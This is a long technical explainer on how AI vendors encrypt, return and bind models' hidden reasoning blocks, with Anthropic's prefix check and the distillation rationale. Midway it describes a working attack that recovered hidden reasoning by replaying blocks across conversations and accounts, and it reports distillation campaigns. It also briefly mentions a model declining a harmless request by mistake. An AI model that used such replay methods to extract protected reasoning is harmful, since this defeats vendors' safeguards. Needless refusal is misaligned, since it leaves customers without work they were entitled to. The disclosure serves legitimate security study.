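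Removing prefill has made some of this research harder. The preference benchmark requires prefills, so it excluded Opus 4.6. Anthropic's automated auditor can still prefill that model's unfinished replies, because the company finds "some modest additional value" in the method for getting the model to describe itself. Outside researchers on the public API can't repeat those tests. They can insert complete replies, or use prefill on older Claude models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

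## Reasoning that customers must carry but cannot read

Developers can still insert complete replies that a hosted model never wrote, but they can't insert reasoning it didn't produce. On recent models they can't read the model's reasoning either, even though their programs have to store it and send it back.

In the shop's second turn, the customer has just sent her order number. The agent has to look up the order, compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit and decide whether to pay. The reasoning behind this, r2, makes a round trip:

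1. The model writes r2 on the vendor's servers.
2. The vendor encrypts r2 with a secret key and returns the result as a thinking block, next to the readable output.
3. The shop's program saves the block in its transcript.
4. With the next request, the program sends the block back, unchanged and in the same place.
5. The vendor's server checks the block, decrypts it and puts the original r2 back into the context for the model to use.

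A turn with tools repeats these steps at every tool call. The request that returns the order record must also include the reasoning that led the agent to look it up. Without that reasoning, the agent would have to work out again what to check.

### Why vendors send it out

The vendor could keep r2 on its own servers, as OpenAI does by default for 30 days, but some customers don't want that. According to a mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers need the encrypted copy if they switch off storage for a request, and so do organizations enrolled in zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. A hospital that uses a model to sort referrals might insist on zero data retention. It would then store the encrypted reasoning but be unable to read it, because only OpenAI has the key. OpenAI would have the reasoning only while processing a request.

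The arrangement also benefits the vendors. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), a study of encrypted reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, notes that a vendor avoids storage costs and can move a conversation between its models without losing the reasoning.

The hospital could carry the reasoning just as easily in plain text, so the encryption needs a separate explanation. Panfilov and colleagues say it is meant to hinder distillation and to keep customers from altering the reasoning to steer the model.

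A vendor can also avoid the problem by discarding the reasoning. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, doing this after each turn. This keeps the context short, but the model has to start its reasoning over. OpenAI now offers a setting that gives some models the available reasoning from all earlier turns.

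### How the readable part shrank

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it charged developers for reasoning that it didn't show them. Later models came with summaries of their reasoning.

For a while, OpenAI's customers also had trouble getting an encrypted copy of the reasoning. In 2025, a developer complained in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that OpenAI refused to supply one for any response it had stored. Customers therefore couldn't resume a conversation with its reasoning after the 30 days, or move the conversation to another project. In mid-2026, developers still had to ask for the encrypted copy with each request. The Responses API now returns it by default, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*.

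Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with extended thinking, returned its full reasoning as ordinary text in February 2025. Three months later, Claude 4 replaced the text with a summary. Anthropic notes that the signature, the encrypted field on each thinking block, has been much longer since Claude 4. The added length is consistent with the change, because the signature now has to contain the reasoning as well as prove that Claude wrote it, which was its only function when developers could read the reasoning.

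In models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the first few lines of a reasoning summary are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic recommends them to developers for improving prompts. Summaries from Claude Mythos Preview lack this detailed opening. By April 2026, with Opus 4.7, Anthropic had stopped returning any readable reasoning unless the developer asked for it.

Today, an ordinary request to Claude Opus 5.5 returns a thinking block with an empty text field. The developer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original reasoning. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way. If r2 runs to 5,000 tokens and its summary to 300, the shop pays for 5,000. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the reply may not help, because several of the newest models can refuse this as an attempt to extract reasoning.

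Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. The shop's staff might read that the kettle arrived 12 days ago and that the agent is now checking the amount. Even this update summarizes a longer note that the model wrote, and the model gets the full note back when the shop's program returns the block.

OpenAI likewise provides summaries only on request, and may first require developers to verify their organization's identity for its latest models. In *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, one developer posted a complete reasoning item, with an identifier, a readable summary and a long encrypted string. The summary showed the model drafting an introduction of under eight words and counting the words in each attempt. The developer noted that the summary is outside the encrypted part, so emptying it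 should make no difference to the model. Anthropic's servers similarly ignore text a developer writes into an empty thinking field. If the shop saw a mistake in a summary of r2 and corrected it there, the agent would still work from the mistake.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full reasoning of the company's open-weight models, and adds that the company will not offer this with its hosted models "for the time being".

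### What a block contains

As of July 2026, no vendor had published a detailed description of its encryption, according to Panfilov and colleagues. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from tests such as Matthew Green's in May.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green examined blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. The core of each was a string of random-looking characters that grew when the model reasoned for longer. If he changed any of them and sent the block back, the API returned an error. He concluded that the blocks contain authenticated ciphertext, which is encrypted text with a built-in check for changes.

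In its general form, authenticated encryption takes a secret key K, a number n that the vendor uses only once, a readable header h and the reasoning r. It produces the ciphertext c and a short tag t:

(c, t) = Encrypt(K, n, h, r)

The shop receives h, n, c and t, but not K. When the shop returns them, the server uses K to check whether t matches h, n and c. If it does, the server decrypts c and recovers r. If the shop has changed even one character, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block. The shop can't calculate a new tag without K. With a tag of 128 bits, a common length, a random guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

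Green guessed that OpenAI uses Fernet, a public format for encrypted messages, and there is good evidence that he was right. Every Fernet message starts with an unencrypted version number and creation time. Willison (2026) printed the beginning of a GPT-5.6 reasoning item in a post of 11 August, and decoding it as Fernet gives a creation time that evening. A customer can therefore tell when OpenAI encrypted a piece of reasoning but cannot read it.

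Anthropic's format is more elaborate. Green found no digital signature in the field that Anthropic calls a signature. The field contains several opaque parts that authenticate one another, so a developer can't replace one of them with the corresponding part from another block. Green could freely change anything outside these parts.

### The rules for sending it back

When a turn uses tools, Anthropic requires the shop to return every thinking block unmodified and in its original order, along with the tool call it belongs to. Outside tool use, the shop may omit reasoning from earlier turns, but it can't leave a gap. For example, it could drop r1 and keep r2 and r3, but it couldn't drop only r2.

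A developer can break these rules by accident. When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, it sends that part in a separate type of block, also encrypted. A program that saves only blocks labeled "thinking" loses that part.

Google attaches its equivalent, the thought signature, to the model's tool calls. Suppose the shop used Gemini 3. The agent's call to look up the order comes with signature A, and its next call, to the refund function, comes with signature B. The next request reports that the refund went through, and Google's *Thought signatures* says that this request fails unless it contains both signatures. When the customer writes again, a new turn begins and Google no longer checks A or B. Google also doesn't require signatures on ordinary text replies, though it warns that leaving them out can make the answers worse.

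Google also publishes two placeholder phrases that a developer can send instead of a signature to skip the check. They are meant for conversations that began on another company's model and for tool calls that the developer's program made without the model. Google strongly discourages inserting such calls but allows it. Because a developer can openly add an invented tool call, the check mainly catches programs that lose signatures by accident.

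OpenAI asks developers who manage their own transcripts to return every item of the model's output. In its current documentation, it also tells them to "preserve the history that produced" the reasoning. OpenAI was less strict in its mid-2026 guide, where it told developers who trimmed their transcripts to leave everything since the last user message untouched but let them shorten what came before.

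OpenAI's API has also required a reasoning item to be sent with the item that follows it. In *How to solve "BadRequestError"*, a 2025 forum thread, the API rejected a reasoning item because it came "without its required following item". The shop could trigger this error by removing a faulty reply but keeping the reasoning just before it. One developer worked out that the program had to supply either the complete following item, including its identifier, or a reference to it.

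| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the current tool-use turn | Must come back complete | Should come back with all other output | Must come back, or the request fails |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Optional, but without gaps | Should come back with all other output | Recommended, not checked |
| A block the developer has altered | Rejected | Rejected | Should come back as received; placeholders skip the check |

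### Pressure to change interfaces

Some developers can't follow OpenAI's rules because they use its older interface, Chat Completions, which can't carry encrypted reasoning. One of them calls this "a huge headache" in *`reasoning.encrypted_content` support for Chat Completions API?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began rejecting some of their requests. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *Gpt-5.6 chat completion reasoning effort*, developers who want the model to use tools must either move to the Responses API or turn reasoning off.

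OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* states the reverse restriction, that from GPT-5.4 on, Chat Completions does not support tool calls when reasoning is off. The error message is probably more accurate for GPT-5.6, since the developer who received it got the program working by turning reasoning off. The reseller APIYI reported in September 2026 that programs with tool calls also had to move to Responses to use GPT-6 Astra.

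A developer in the GPT-5.6 thread called this "lock-in" and threatened to switch to Gemini. OpenAI does have a technical reason, since in Chat Completions the model would lose its reasoning at every tool call and probably do worse work. Developers on the forum disagreed about whether OpenAI could fix this within the old interface, and one argued that adding encrypted reasoning would break existing programs. But Google does something very similar in its own interface compatible with Chat Completions, where it puts the thought signature in an extra field on the tool call. OpenAI could presumably have done the same, so the developers have a point in calling the move to Responses OpenAI's choice.

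### Compacted history

When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, they also encrypt ordinary text. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which said that the user's messages stay as they were, while a single encrypted item that the developer can't read replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to pass the output of its separate compaction endpoint to the next request unchanged.

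If a1 mistakenly included a promise of a 60-day return period, the shop could still read the customer's messages after compaction, but the promise might now be inside the encrypted item. The shop can keep a copy of the old transcript, but it can't tell from that copy whether the compacted version includes the mistake, and it can't edit the compacted version to remove it. It would have to correct a1 in the old transcript and compact it again.

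### Secrecy, integrity and binding

Encryption can protect a block in three separate ways. Secrecy means the customer can't read it, and integrity means nobody can alter it without the server detecting the change. Binding means nobody can use it outside the place it came from, which might be a conversation, an account or a model. A train ticket with a forgery-proof stamp but no name has integrity without binding, because anyone can travel on it even though nobody can change the date.

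The blocks that Green tested in May were unreadable to customers and protected against alteration, but very little tied them to their original context. He sent unaltered blocks back in the wrong order, in different conversations and from different accounts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returned an error. OpenAI's models also accepted one another's blocks, while Claude models were more selective.

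A server might accept a block without the model using it, so Green checked the replies for signs of use and usually found none. But in one test, a number that GPT-5.5 had reasoned about in one session appeared unprompted in a new session on a different account, so the model had evidently used the reasoning.

Green inferred that each vendor probably encrypts all its customers' reasoning with a single key. That is the simplest explanation, and Panfilov and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but the tests don't quite prove it. The readable header on a block can include a label for the key, so a vendor with a separate key for every customer could look up the right one and decrypt the block no matter who sent it. The tests do prove that the servers weren't checking where a block came from.

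Three months earlier, however, some OpenAI blocks had failed such a check. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes the problem at LiteLLM, a company whose software distributes requests among several accounts. Some of its users spread their traffic over different OpenAI organizations, or over different regions of Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that also sells OpenAI's models. Their first requests always worked, but a follow-up failed if the software sent it to a different account from the one that had produced the reasoning. If the accounts shared the work equally, this would happen to about half of first follow-ups with two accounts and about four in five with five accounts.

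According to the error message, the block's "organization_id did not match the target organization". Poixe, which resells access to AI models, reports the same error.

Kankute and colleagues believe that OpenAI encrypts each organization's reasoning with its own key, but their error message suggests otherwise. A server that tried the wrong key could detect only that the authentication tag didn't match. It couldn't report that two organizations differ without identifying the one the block came from. Fernet has no unencrypted space for that information, so if Green is right about the format, the server had probably decrypted the block and found the organization's identifier inside. This could happen with a single key for all organizations. In that case, the reports differ only on whether OpenAI compared the identifier with the sender's.

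The check may have been specific to Azure, since the example from Kankute and colleagues involves two Azure regions, while Green used OpenAI accounts. OpenAI may also have relaxed the check between February and May, or Green's two accounts may have belonged to the same organization, though he doesn't suggest this. By July, Panfilov and colleagues could reuse blocks across users at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so any check that remained at OpenAI did not cover every case.

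The two companies dealt with the error differently. LiteLLM's software now marks each block with the account that produced it, sends the follow-up to that account, and removes the mark before OpenAI receives the block. Poixe deletes the reasoning from requests and warns its customers that the model may become less consistent over several turns or keep changing its plans. If the shop bought access through Poixe, its agent would lose r2 even though the shop had edited nothing.

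### What weak binding led to

Green reported his results to both vendors. OpenAI couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green called this decision reasonable, but he still urged both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts. He couldn't name a specific harm this would prevent.

Panfilov and colleagues turned Green's idea into a working attack, as Green noted in an August update to his post. They recovered readable reasoning from models at all three vendors by reusing blocks outside their original conversations. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the blocks weren't bound to those conversations and the vendors' own servers would decrypt them in others. Willison notes that the attack stopped working after the researchers informed the vendors.

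Anthropic has since documented several kinds of binding. Thinking blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Each model can also read blocks only from certain others. On Anthropic's own API, a developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 mid-conversation keeps the earlier reasoning, but a developer who switches the other way loses it. The API drops blocks made unusable by either the account or the model restriction without returning an error.

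A company with one account and one model would never notice these two rules. It is more likely to notice the rule that ties a block to its conversation, because that rule can affect any developer who edits a transcript. Anthropic applies it on seven models.

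## Anthropic's check that nothing before the reasoning has changed

Anthropic calls its rules on reusing old reasoning "preserved thinking." On the seven models with these rules, a thinking block from an earlier turn reaches the model only if nothing before the block has changed and the current model can read the block.

New accounts can still edit the context around a thinking block if they let the server discard the reasoning that the edit invalidates. Anthropic explained this in its announcement, after first writing that these accounts "can no longer edit the context around a thinking block".

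### The rule in general form

Take any thinking block in a conversation, call it block i, and write Pᵢ for its prefix:

Pᵢ = (system prompt, tools, messages before block i)

The model can use block i in a new request only if all of these hold:

- Pᵢ now = Pᵢ when the model produced the block.
- The model answering the new request can read blocks from the model that produced block i.
- If block i came from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, the new request comes from the same account or a linked one.

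The two versions of Pᵢ must match byte for byte, but Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists a few exceptions. A developer may remove thinking blocks, starting with the oldest, and may move the markers that control caching. Settings outside the system prompt, tools and messages, such as reasoning effort, may also change.

The formula describes how the check behaves, but Anthropic hasn't published how the check is built. One simple design would put a hash of the prefix inside the encrypted block. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different code. The server could recalculate the hash from the returned transcript and compare the two, without storing the conversation. Anthropic probably uses something more detailed than one hash for the whole prefix. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*,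 the error message can identify the part that changed, such as the tools or the first message that differs, and a single hash wouldn't be enough to do that.

### The refund agent under the rule

The shop's third request adds u3 to the end of the transcript. Everything before r1 and r2 is the same as before, so the agent gets both back. By the fourth request, the transcript also contains r3 and a3, and the shop's options look like this:

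| What the shop does before the fourth request | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds u4 and changes nothing else | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Corrects a3 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Corrects a2 | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Edits u2 | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Changes S or T | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Removes r1 | Removed | Valid | Valid |
| Removes only r2 | Valid | Removed | Invalid |

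Editing the latest reply doesn't invalidate any reasoning, because none follows it yet. Testers can therefore put an invented promise into the agent's most recent reply and keep all the earlier reasoning.

But the shop should sometimes remove a valid block. Suppose the agent made a mistake in r2 and so gave the wrong refund amount in a2. If the shop corrects a2, r2 is still valid because it came before the corrected text. The agent then sees the right amount in its reply and its old argument for the wrong one. The shop would do better to remove r2 as well, along with r3, which the correction has invalidated.

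A turn with a tool call usually contains more than one thinking block. In the second turn, the agent may reason once before looking up the order and again after receiving the record. If the shop later deletes the record to save space, only the first block survives.

Some edits are unintentional. If the shop's program writes the current date into S with every request, a conversation that runs past midnight loses all its reasoning. The same problem can occur when the customer's first message links to a photo of the broken kettle. The check covers the contents of the image file, not its address, so a new link to the same file is harmless. But if the shop's website later replaces the photo with a smaller copy at the same address, every thinking block after that message fails the check.

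### Errors and dropped blocks

When a block fails the prefix check, the API by default rejects the whole request with error 400, the standard code for an invalid request, and a message that the block "is bound to a different conversation". The shop gets this message even for correcting a single word in an old reply, because the correction changes the prefix. The wording better fits a customer who has copied reasoning from one conversation into another, which also changes the prefix.

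Many programs automatically resend a failed request, but Anthropic warns that this won't help because the same transcript fails every time. Fixing the program doesn't repair conversations it has already saved with the edit in them. To continue one of those, the shop can delete the block named in the error and every thinking block after it, leaving the readable text in place. It can also have the server do this by changing `prefix_mismatch_behavior` from "error" to "drop_block". By the general rule, restoring the exact original text should also work, if the shop still has a copy.

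If the shop relies on the server to remove old reasoning, it may lose new reasoning too. With "drop_block", Anthropic says, the API drops the mismatched block and every thinking block after it. Suppose the shop edits u2 and leaves r2 and r3 in its stored transcript. The agent answers the fourth request with new reasoning, r4, which in the fifth request comes after a block that still fails the check. Read literally, Anthropic's description means that the server would drop r4 too, so the agent could never build on its new reasoning. The shop can avoid this risk by deleting r2 and r3 from its own copy.

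The program can also request a list, called `input_transformations`, that gives the position of each dropped block and the reason it was dropped. Anthropic suggests running a normal conversation with dropping switched on and logging this list on every turn. If the list stays empty, the program isn't changing its history. For a finished product, Anthropic recommends leaving the setting on "error" if a mismatch could only mean a bug, because dropping blocks would let the bug go unnoticed.

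The prefix check is the only one of Anthropic's tests that gives the developer this choice.

| Why the block fails | What the API does |
|---|---|
| The encrypted part is altered, cut short or empty | Returns an error, even with "drop_block" |
| The prefix has changed | Returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that |
| The current model can't read the block | Drops the block without an error |
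| The block belongs to an unlinked account, on the models that check this | Drops the block without an error |

On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the "drop_block" setting works only with adaptive thinking, the mode in which Claude decides when and how much to reason. Developers using other modes on those models have to delete the blocks themselves.

### The cost of dropped reasoning

Anthropic doesn't charge for a thinking block that it drops when the developer switches to a model or account that can't use it. But dropping the block can cost more than keeping it, because the agent may have to redo the reasoning, and output is far more expensive than cached input. On Fable 5.1, output costs $50 per million tokens and cached input $0.25, according to Anthropic. If r2 contains 5,000 tokens, sending it back from the cache costs about an eighth of a cent, while producing it again costs 25 cents, 200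 times as much. This is close to the worst case, since the agent may need only part of r2, and a2 probably states r2's conclusion.

The edit also breaks the prompt cache from that point on. Because the edit always comes before the first block that fails the check, the shop would pay most of that cost even if it could keep the reasoning. The new version of the transcript then goes into the cache, so the shop pays only once for a single edit, but a program that edits something before every request pays every time.

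This difference explains two statements from Anthropic that seem to conflict. The migration guide says that dropping blocks once, for example when compacting a conversation, has little effect, but in its announcement Anthropic warns that dropping blocks "can significantly increase output tokens" and advises developers to do it only while they update their programs.

The effect on quality is harder to estimate. The bug that Anthropic found in Claude Code last spring discarded reasoning on every turn, so it shows what can go wrong when a program rewrites S with each request. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a shop corrects one old reply.

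### Which customers the check affects

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tightened their validation of reasoning blocks after a disclosure by Panfilov and colleagues, which became public in August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's prefix check does not yet apply to every customer.

| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Applies | Applies |
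| Fable 5.1 | Applies | Doesn't apply by default |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Applies | Doesn't apply by default |

Anthropic says it started with new accounts because abuse related to distillation is most concentrated there. It announced in the migration guide for Fable 5.1 that it would enforce the check for every account on future models, and it has done so with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

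The table leaves out the seventh model, Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether it runs the check. The migration guide says it doesn't, but the current documentation lists it among the models that do. The current documentation is more likely to be right. Only approved customers can use Mythos 5.1.

On an older account, the server still compares the prefixes and records any mismatch, but it acts on a mismatch only if the request includes the mismatch setting. Two developers can therefore run the same program on Opus 5.5 and get different results. A framework's author probably has an older account, which accepts an edited transcript, while new users running the framework on their own accounts get errors. Anthropic warns about this and advises authors to include the setting in their tests, because it enforces the check on any account.

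The cutoff also covers accounts at the cloud companies that resell Claude. On Google Cloud, Anthropic applies it to projects, so a company that has used Claude for years might become subject to the check on Opus 5.5 just by starting a new project.

A developer who buys access through a reseller has less information about when the check applies. OpenRouter, which passes requests to several providers, says that some of them already return the error and the rest could start at any time. It tells customers not to "rely on history edits succeeding". OpenRouter forwards the error and doesn't drop blocks for its customers, though they can choose "drop_block" themselves through its version of the Messages API. The age of the customer's account may not matter, because the result depends on which provider serves the request. A program could work in the morning and fail in the afternoon with no change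 to its code. Anthropic and OpenRouter both advise testing with the setting on, which will find the edits but won't show which providers currently enforce the check.

People who use Claude Code or the Claude app don't have to change anything, because Anthropic's own software manages the thinking blocks.

### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

The rule about which models can read a block mostly works in one direction. On Anthropic's own API, the newer models' reasoning can carry over as follows:

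| Model that produced the reasoning | Other models that can read it |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Each other, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Each other |

Every Claude model can also read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Reasoning can generally move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. An exception is Fable 5.1, which can read blocks from Opus 5.5 but not from the smaller Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

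Suppose the shop uses Haiku 5.5 for routine refunds and moves disputed cases to Opus 5.5. When a customer disputes a decision, Opus receives all of Haiku's reasoning. After Opus settles the dispute, the shop hands the conversation back to Haiku to arrange the return label. Haiku sees Opus's decision and its own earlier reasoning, but not Opus's reasoning. If the customer objects again and the shop returns to Opus, Opus can read both models' reasoning, provided the shop has kept all the blocks in its transcript.

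That last step works because the API drops a block only from the current request and never changes the shop's copy. Anthropic also doesn't count a dropped block as a change to the prefix, so the blocks from both models stay valid. A developer who deleted the blocks that Haiku can't read would lose them permanently.

On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the same shop would also lose Haiku's reasoning when it moved a dispute up to Opus. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 can read Haiku 5.5's blocks only on the Claude API and on one of the two versions of Claude that Google Cloud offers.

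A developer can also lose reasoning without choosing to switch models. When Fable 5.1 declines a request for safety reasons, the developer can have Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answer instead. Neither can read Fable's reasoning blocks, so the replacement starts without the reasoning from earlier turns. If Fable declined a harmless request by mistake, the customer gets a weaker model that also has less information about the work so far.

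### Switching accounts

An account means an organization on Anthropic's own API and an Amazon account on Bedrock. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization, so a company with separate accounts for testing and live use can normally move a conversation between them.

A company that divides its traffic between unlinked accounts has a less visible problem than LiteLLM's customers had with OpenAI. Their follow-up requests failed with an error, so they at least knew where to look. With Sonnet 5.5, the follow-up succeeds, but the model answers without its earlier reasoning, and the company might notice only that replies are slower and use more tokens. A working reply is usually better than an error for an agent that people rely on, but a company that spreads requests this way should log the dropped blocks.

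The same thing can happen to an individual. If a programmer switches accounts in the middle of a Claude Code session, the next response is slower and uses more tokens.

The API can also leave out a thinking block if it came from another customer's account and that account is no longer in good standing. This applies even on Opus 5, which has no prefix check. For example, a contractor who took over a transcript from a suspended client would get the text but might not get the reasoning.

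### Substitutes for editing

Anthropic generally advises adding to a conversation and never changing what is already there. For most of the common reasons to edit, it offers a way to get the same result by adding instead.

| What the shop wants to change | Substitute | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions in S | A system message added later | Some older models don't accept it |
| The tools in T | A message that adds or withdraws a tool | In beta; excludes some tools |
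| A reminder meant for one turn | A system message that expires | In beta; text only |
| Old tool results | Clearing on Anthropic's servers | Follows a rule, such as keeping the most recent results |
| The older part of a long conversation | Compaction on Anthropic's servers | In beta; Claude writes the summary |
| One wrong sentence in an old reply | None that keeps the later reasoning | |

#### Instructions and tools

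To update the date, the shop leaves S unchanged and adds a system message with the new date at the end of the conversation. The message must come after a customer's message or a tool result and before the agent's next turn. When this feature first appeared, only Opus 4.8 supported it, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* listed it as unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic now lists eleven supported models, including all seven with preserved thinking but not Sonnet 5.

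Sonnet 5 also has no prefix check, so the gap matters mainly when a conversation moves between models. If the shop sends one turn to Sonnet 5, it has to leave the added system message out of that request but keep it in the stored transcript. If the shop deletes the message from the transcript and then goes back to Opus 5.5, the prefix has changed and the request can fail.

On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the position of the message can matter too. Anthropic trained these models to resist instructions planted in tool results, and they can mistake a system message placed directly after a tool result for a planted instruction and ignore it. If a fraud warning arrives just after the agent has looked up an order, the shop can add a message telling the agent not to issue the refund, but its own program should also block the refund function.

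Tool changes work similarly. The shop leaves T unchanged and adds a message that withdraws the refund function from that point on. In the first version of the feature, the shop could add a tool later only if it had already described the tool in T and marked it as hidden. A newer version, which needs a different beta setting, lets the message include the full description of a new tool, so the shop could introduce store credit halfway through a conversation without having planned for it. Tools that let Claude operate a computer or browser must still be in T from the start.

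#### Reminders

Many agents send the model a short reminder before each step and delete it afterwards so that copies don't pile up. Deleting it changes the text before any reasoning the model has done since. As a substitute, Anthropic offers a system message that expires when the next user message arrives, even if that message only carries a tool result. The developer keeps the expired message in the transcript and continues to send it, but the model no longer sees it and the developer no longer pays for it.

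The reminder shows that the check tests the transcript the developer sends, not the context the model finally receives. Anthropic's servers can remove a reminder from the model's context without invalidating any reasoning, but a developer who deletes it from the transcript invalidates the reasoning that follows. A valid thinking block may therefore refer to text that is no longer in the model's context.

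#### Old tool results and long conversations

The same is true of clearing old tool results on the server. The reasoning that followed the kettle's order record stays valid if Anthropic's servers clear the record, but not if the shop deletes it from its own transcript. Server-side clearing follows a general rule about which results to keep, so the shop can't use it to correct a figure in the record.

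Most developers will probably encounter the check through compaction. Anthropic calls compaction in the developer's own program "likely the most common reason integrations need to change". Whether a program has to change depends on what it keeps when it compacts.

The simplest method replaces the whole history with a summary and the customer's new message. No old thinking blocks remain to fail the check, and programs that already work this way need no changes. Anthropic recommends this method and says that for most work it performs about as well as more elaborate ones, partly because its models are trained on long tasks with it.

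Other programs summarize the older turns and keep the latest ones word for word. If the shop summarizes the first two turns as c and keeps the third, the new transcript is S, T, c, u3, r3, a3, u4. The agent produced r3 from the full history, not from c, so r3 fails the check. The shop can delete r3 and keep the readable text, or it can let Anthropic write the summary.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions of that service. With compaction on demand, the shop requests a summary of the older turns and puts the returned block at the start of its transcript. The turns it keeps can retain their reasoning under certain conditions. With compaction at a threshold, the server writes a summary when the conversation reaches a set length. The shop can put recent turns back, but without their reasoning.

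Some programs write the summary in the background while the conversation continues, so that the customer doesn't have to wait. If the shop's own program does this, every thinking block produced while the summary is being written becomes invalid once the summary replaces the old turns. Compaction on demand can also run in the background and can preserve those blocks.

A developer can give Anthropic's service a different prompt, for instance to make sure the summary keeps delivery dates, but Claude still writes the summary. Under the new rule, a company that has built a better summarizer of its own, perhaps one that always keeps order numbers exactly, must choose between using it and preserving the reasoning from the turns it keeps. On-demand compaction only partly solves this problem.

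#### Single corrections

Nothing in the table helps with an isolated mistake deep in a conversation. If a1 contains the wrong return period and the agent has reasoned for twenty turns since, the shop has two options. It can add a correction at the end, which keeps all the reasoning but leaves the wrong period in the context, or it can rewrite a1 and lose all the reasoning that followed. Anthropic tells developers not to cut individual turns out of the middle of a transcript, because no arrangement of the remaining turns avoids the loss.

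Message threads, described in Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026), don't offer a third option. To change a1, the shop would presumably have to start a new thread with the whole corrected transcript. Threads should still make accidental edits less likely during an active session, because the developer no longer resends the old messages.

For the refund agent, the appended correction will usually be the better choice, because the return period is a single fact that a clear later message should override. Rewriting makes more sense when the mistake has shaped most of what followed, because the reasoning the shop would lose is then probably wrong too. The choice is harder in long tasks that mix good and bad reasoning, because the shop can't read the blocks to tell them apart.

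## The argument from distillation

A shop that corrects one old reply loses reasoning it has paid for, even though it has no interest in training a model. Anthropic imposes that loss mainly to hinder distillation, the training of other models on Claude's outputs. In November 2026, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for the same reason. The case for such rules depends on five claims:

1. A model's hidden reasoning is much better training material than the text customers can already read.
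2. Distillers commonly extract it by changing the context around it.
3. Models trained on it gain dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards.
4. Tying the reasoning to an unchanged prefix greatly reduces how much distillers get.
5. No measure that costs lawful customers less would work as well.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, hidden reasoning might be valuable even if most distillers manage without it. The last claim matters most to the shop, because a restriction can work and still burden lawful customers more than necessary.

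### The campaigns that vendors have reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers.

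| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for training another model, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. It relied on network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it.

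DeepSeek has disputed a similar charge before. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by DeepSeek researchers among the rebuttals to earlier claims that the company had used American models' outputs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) covers a later accusation by OpenAI and mentions a request to Moonshot for comment, but no reply.

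The February figures are good evidence of large-scale distillation, but they reveal little about editing. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and it wanted coding and tool use, which any customer can observe in Claude's output. Anthropic mentions reasoning twice. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces a plausible reconstruction rather than the hidden text. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't say how.

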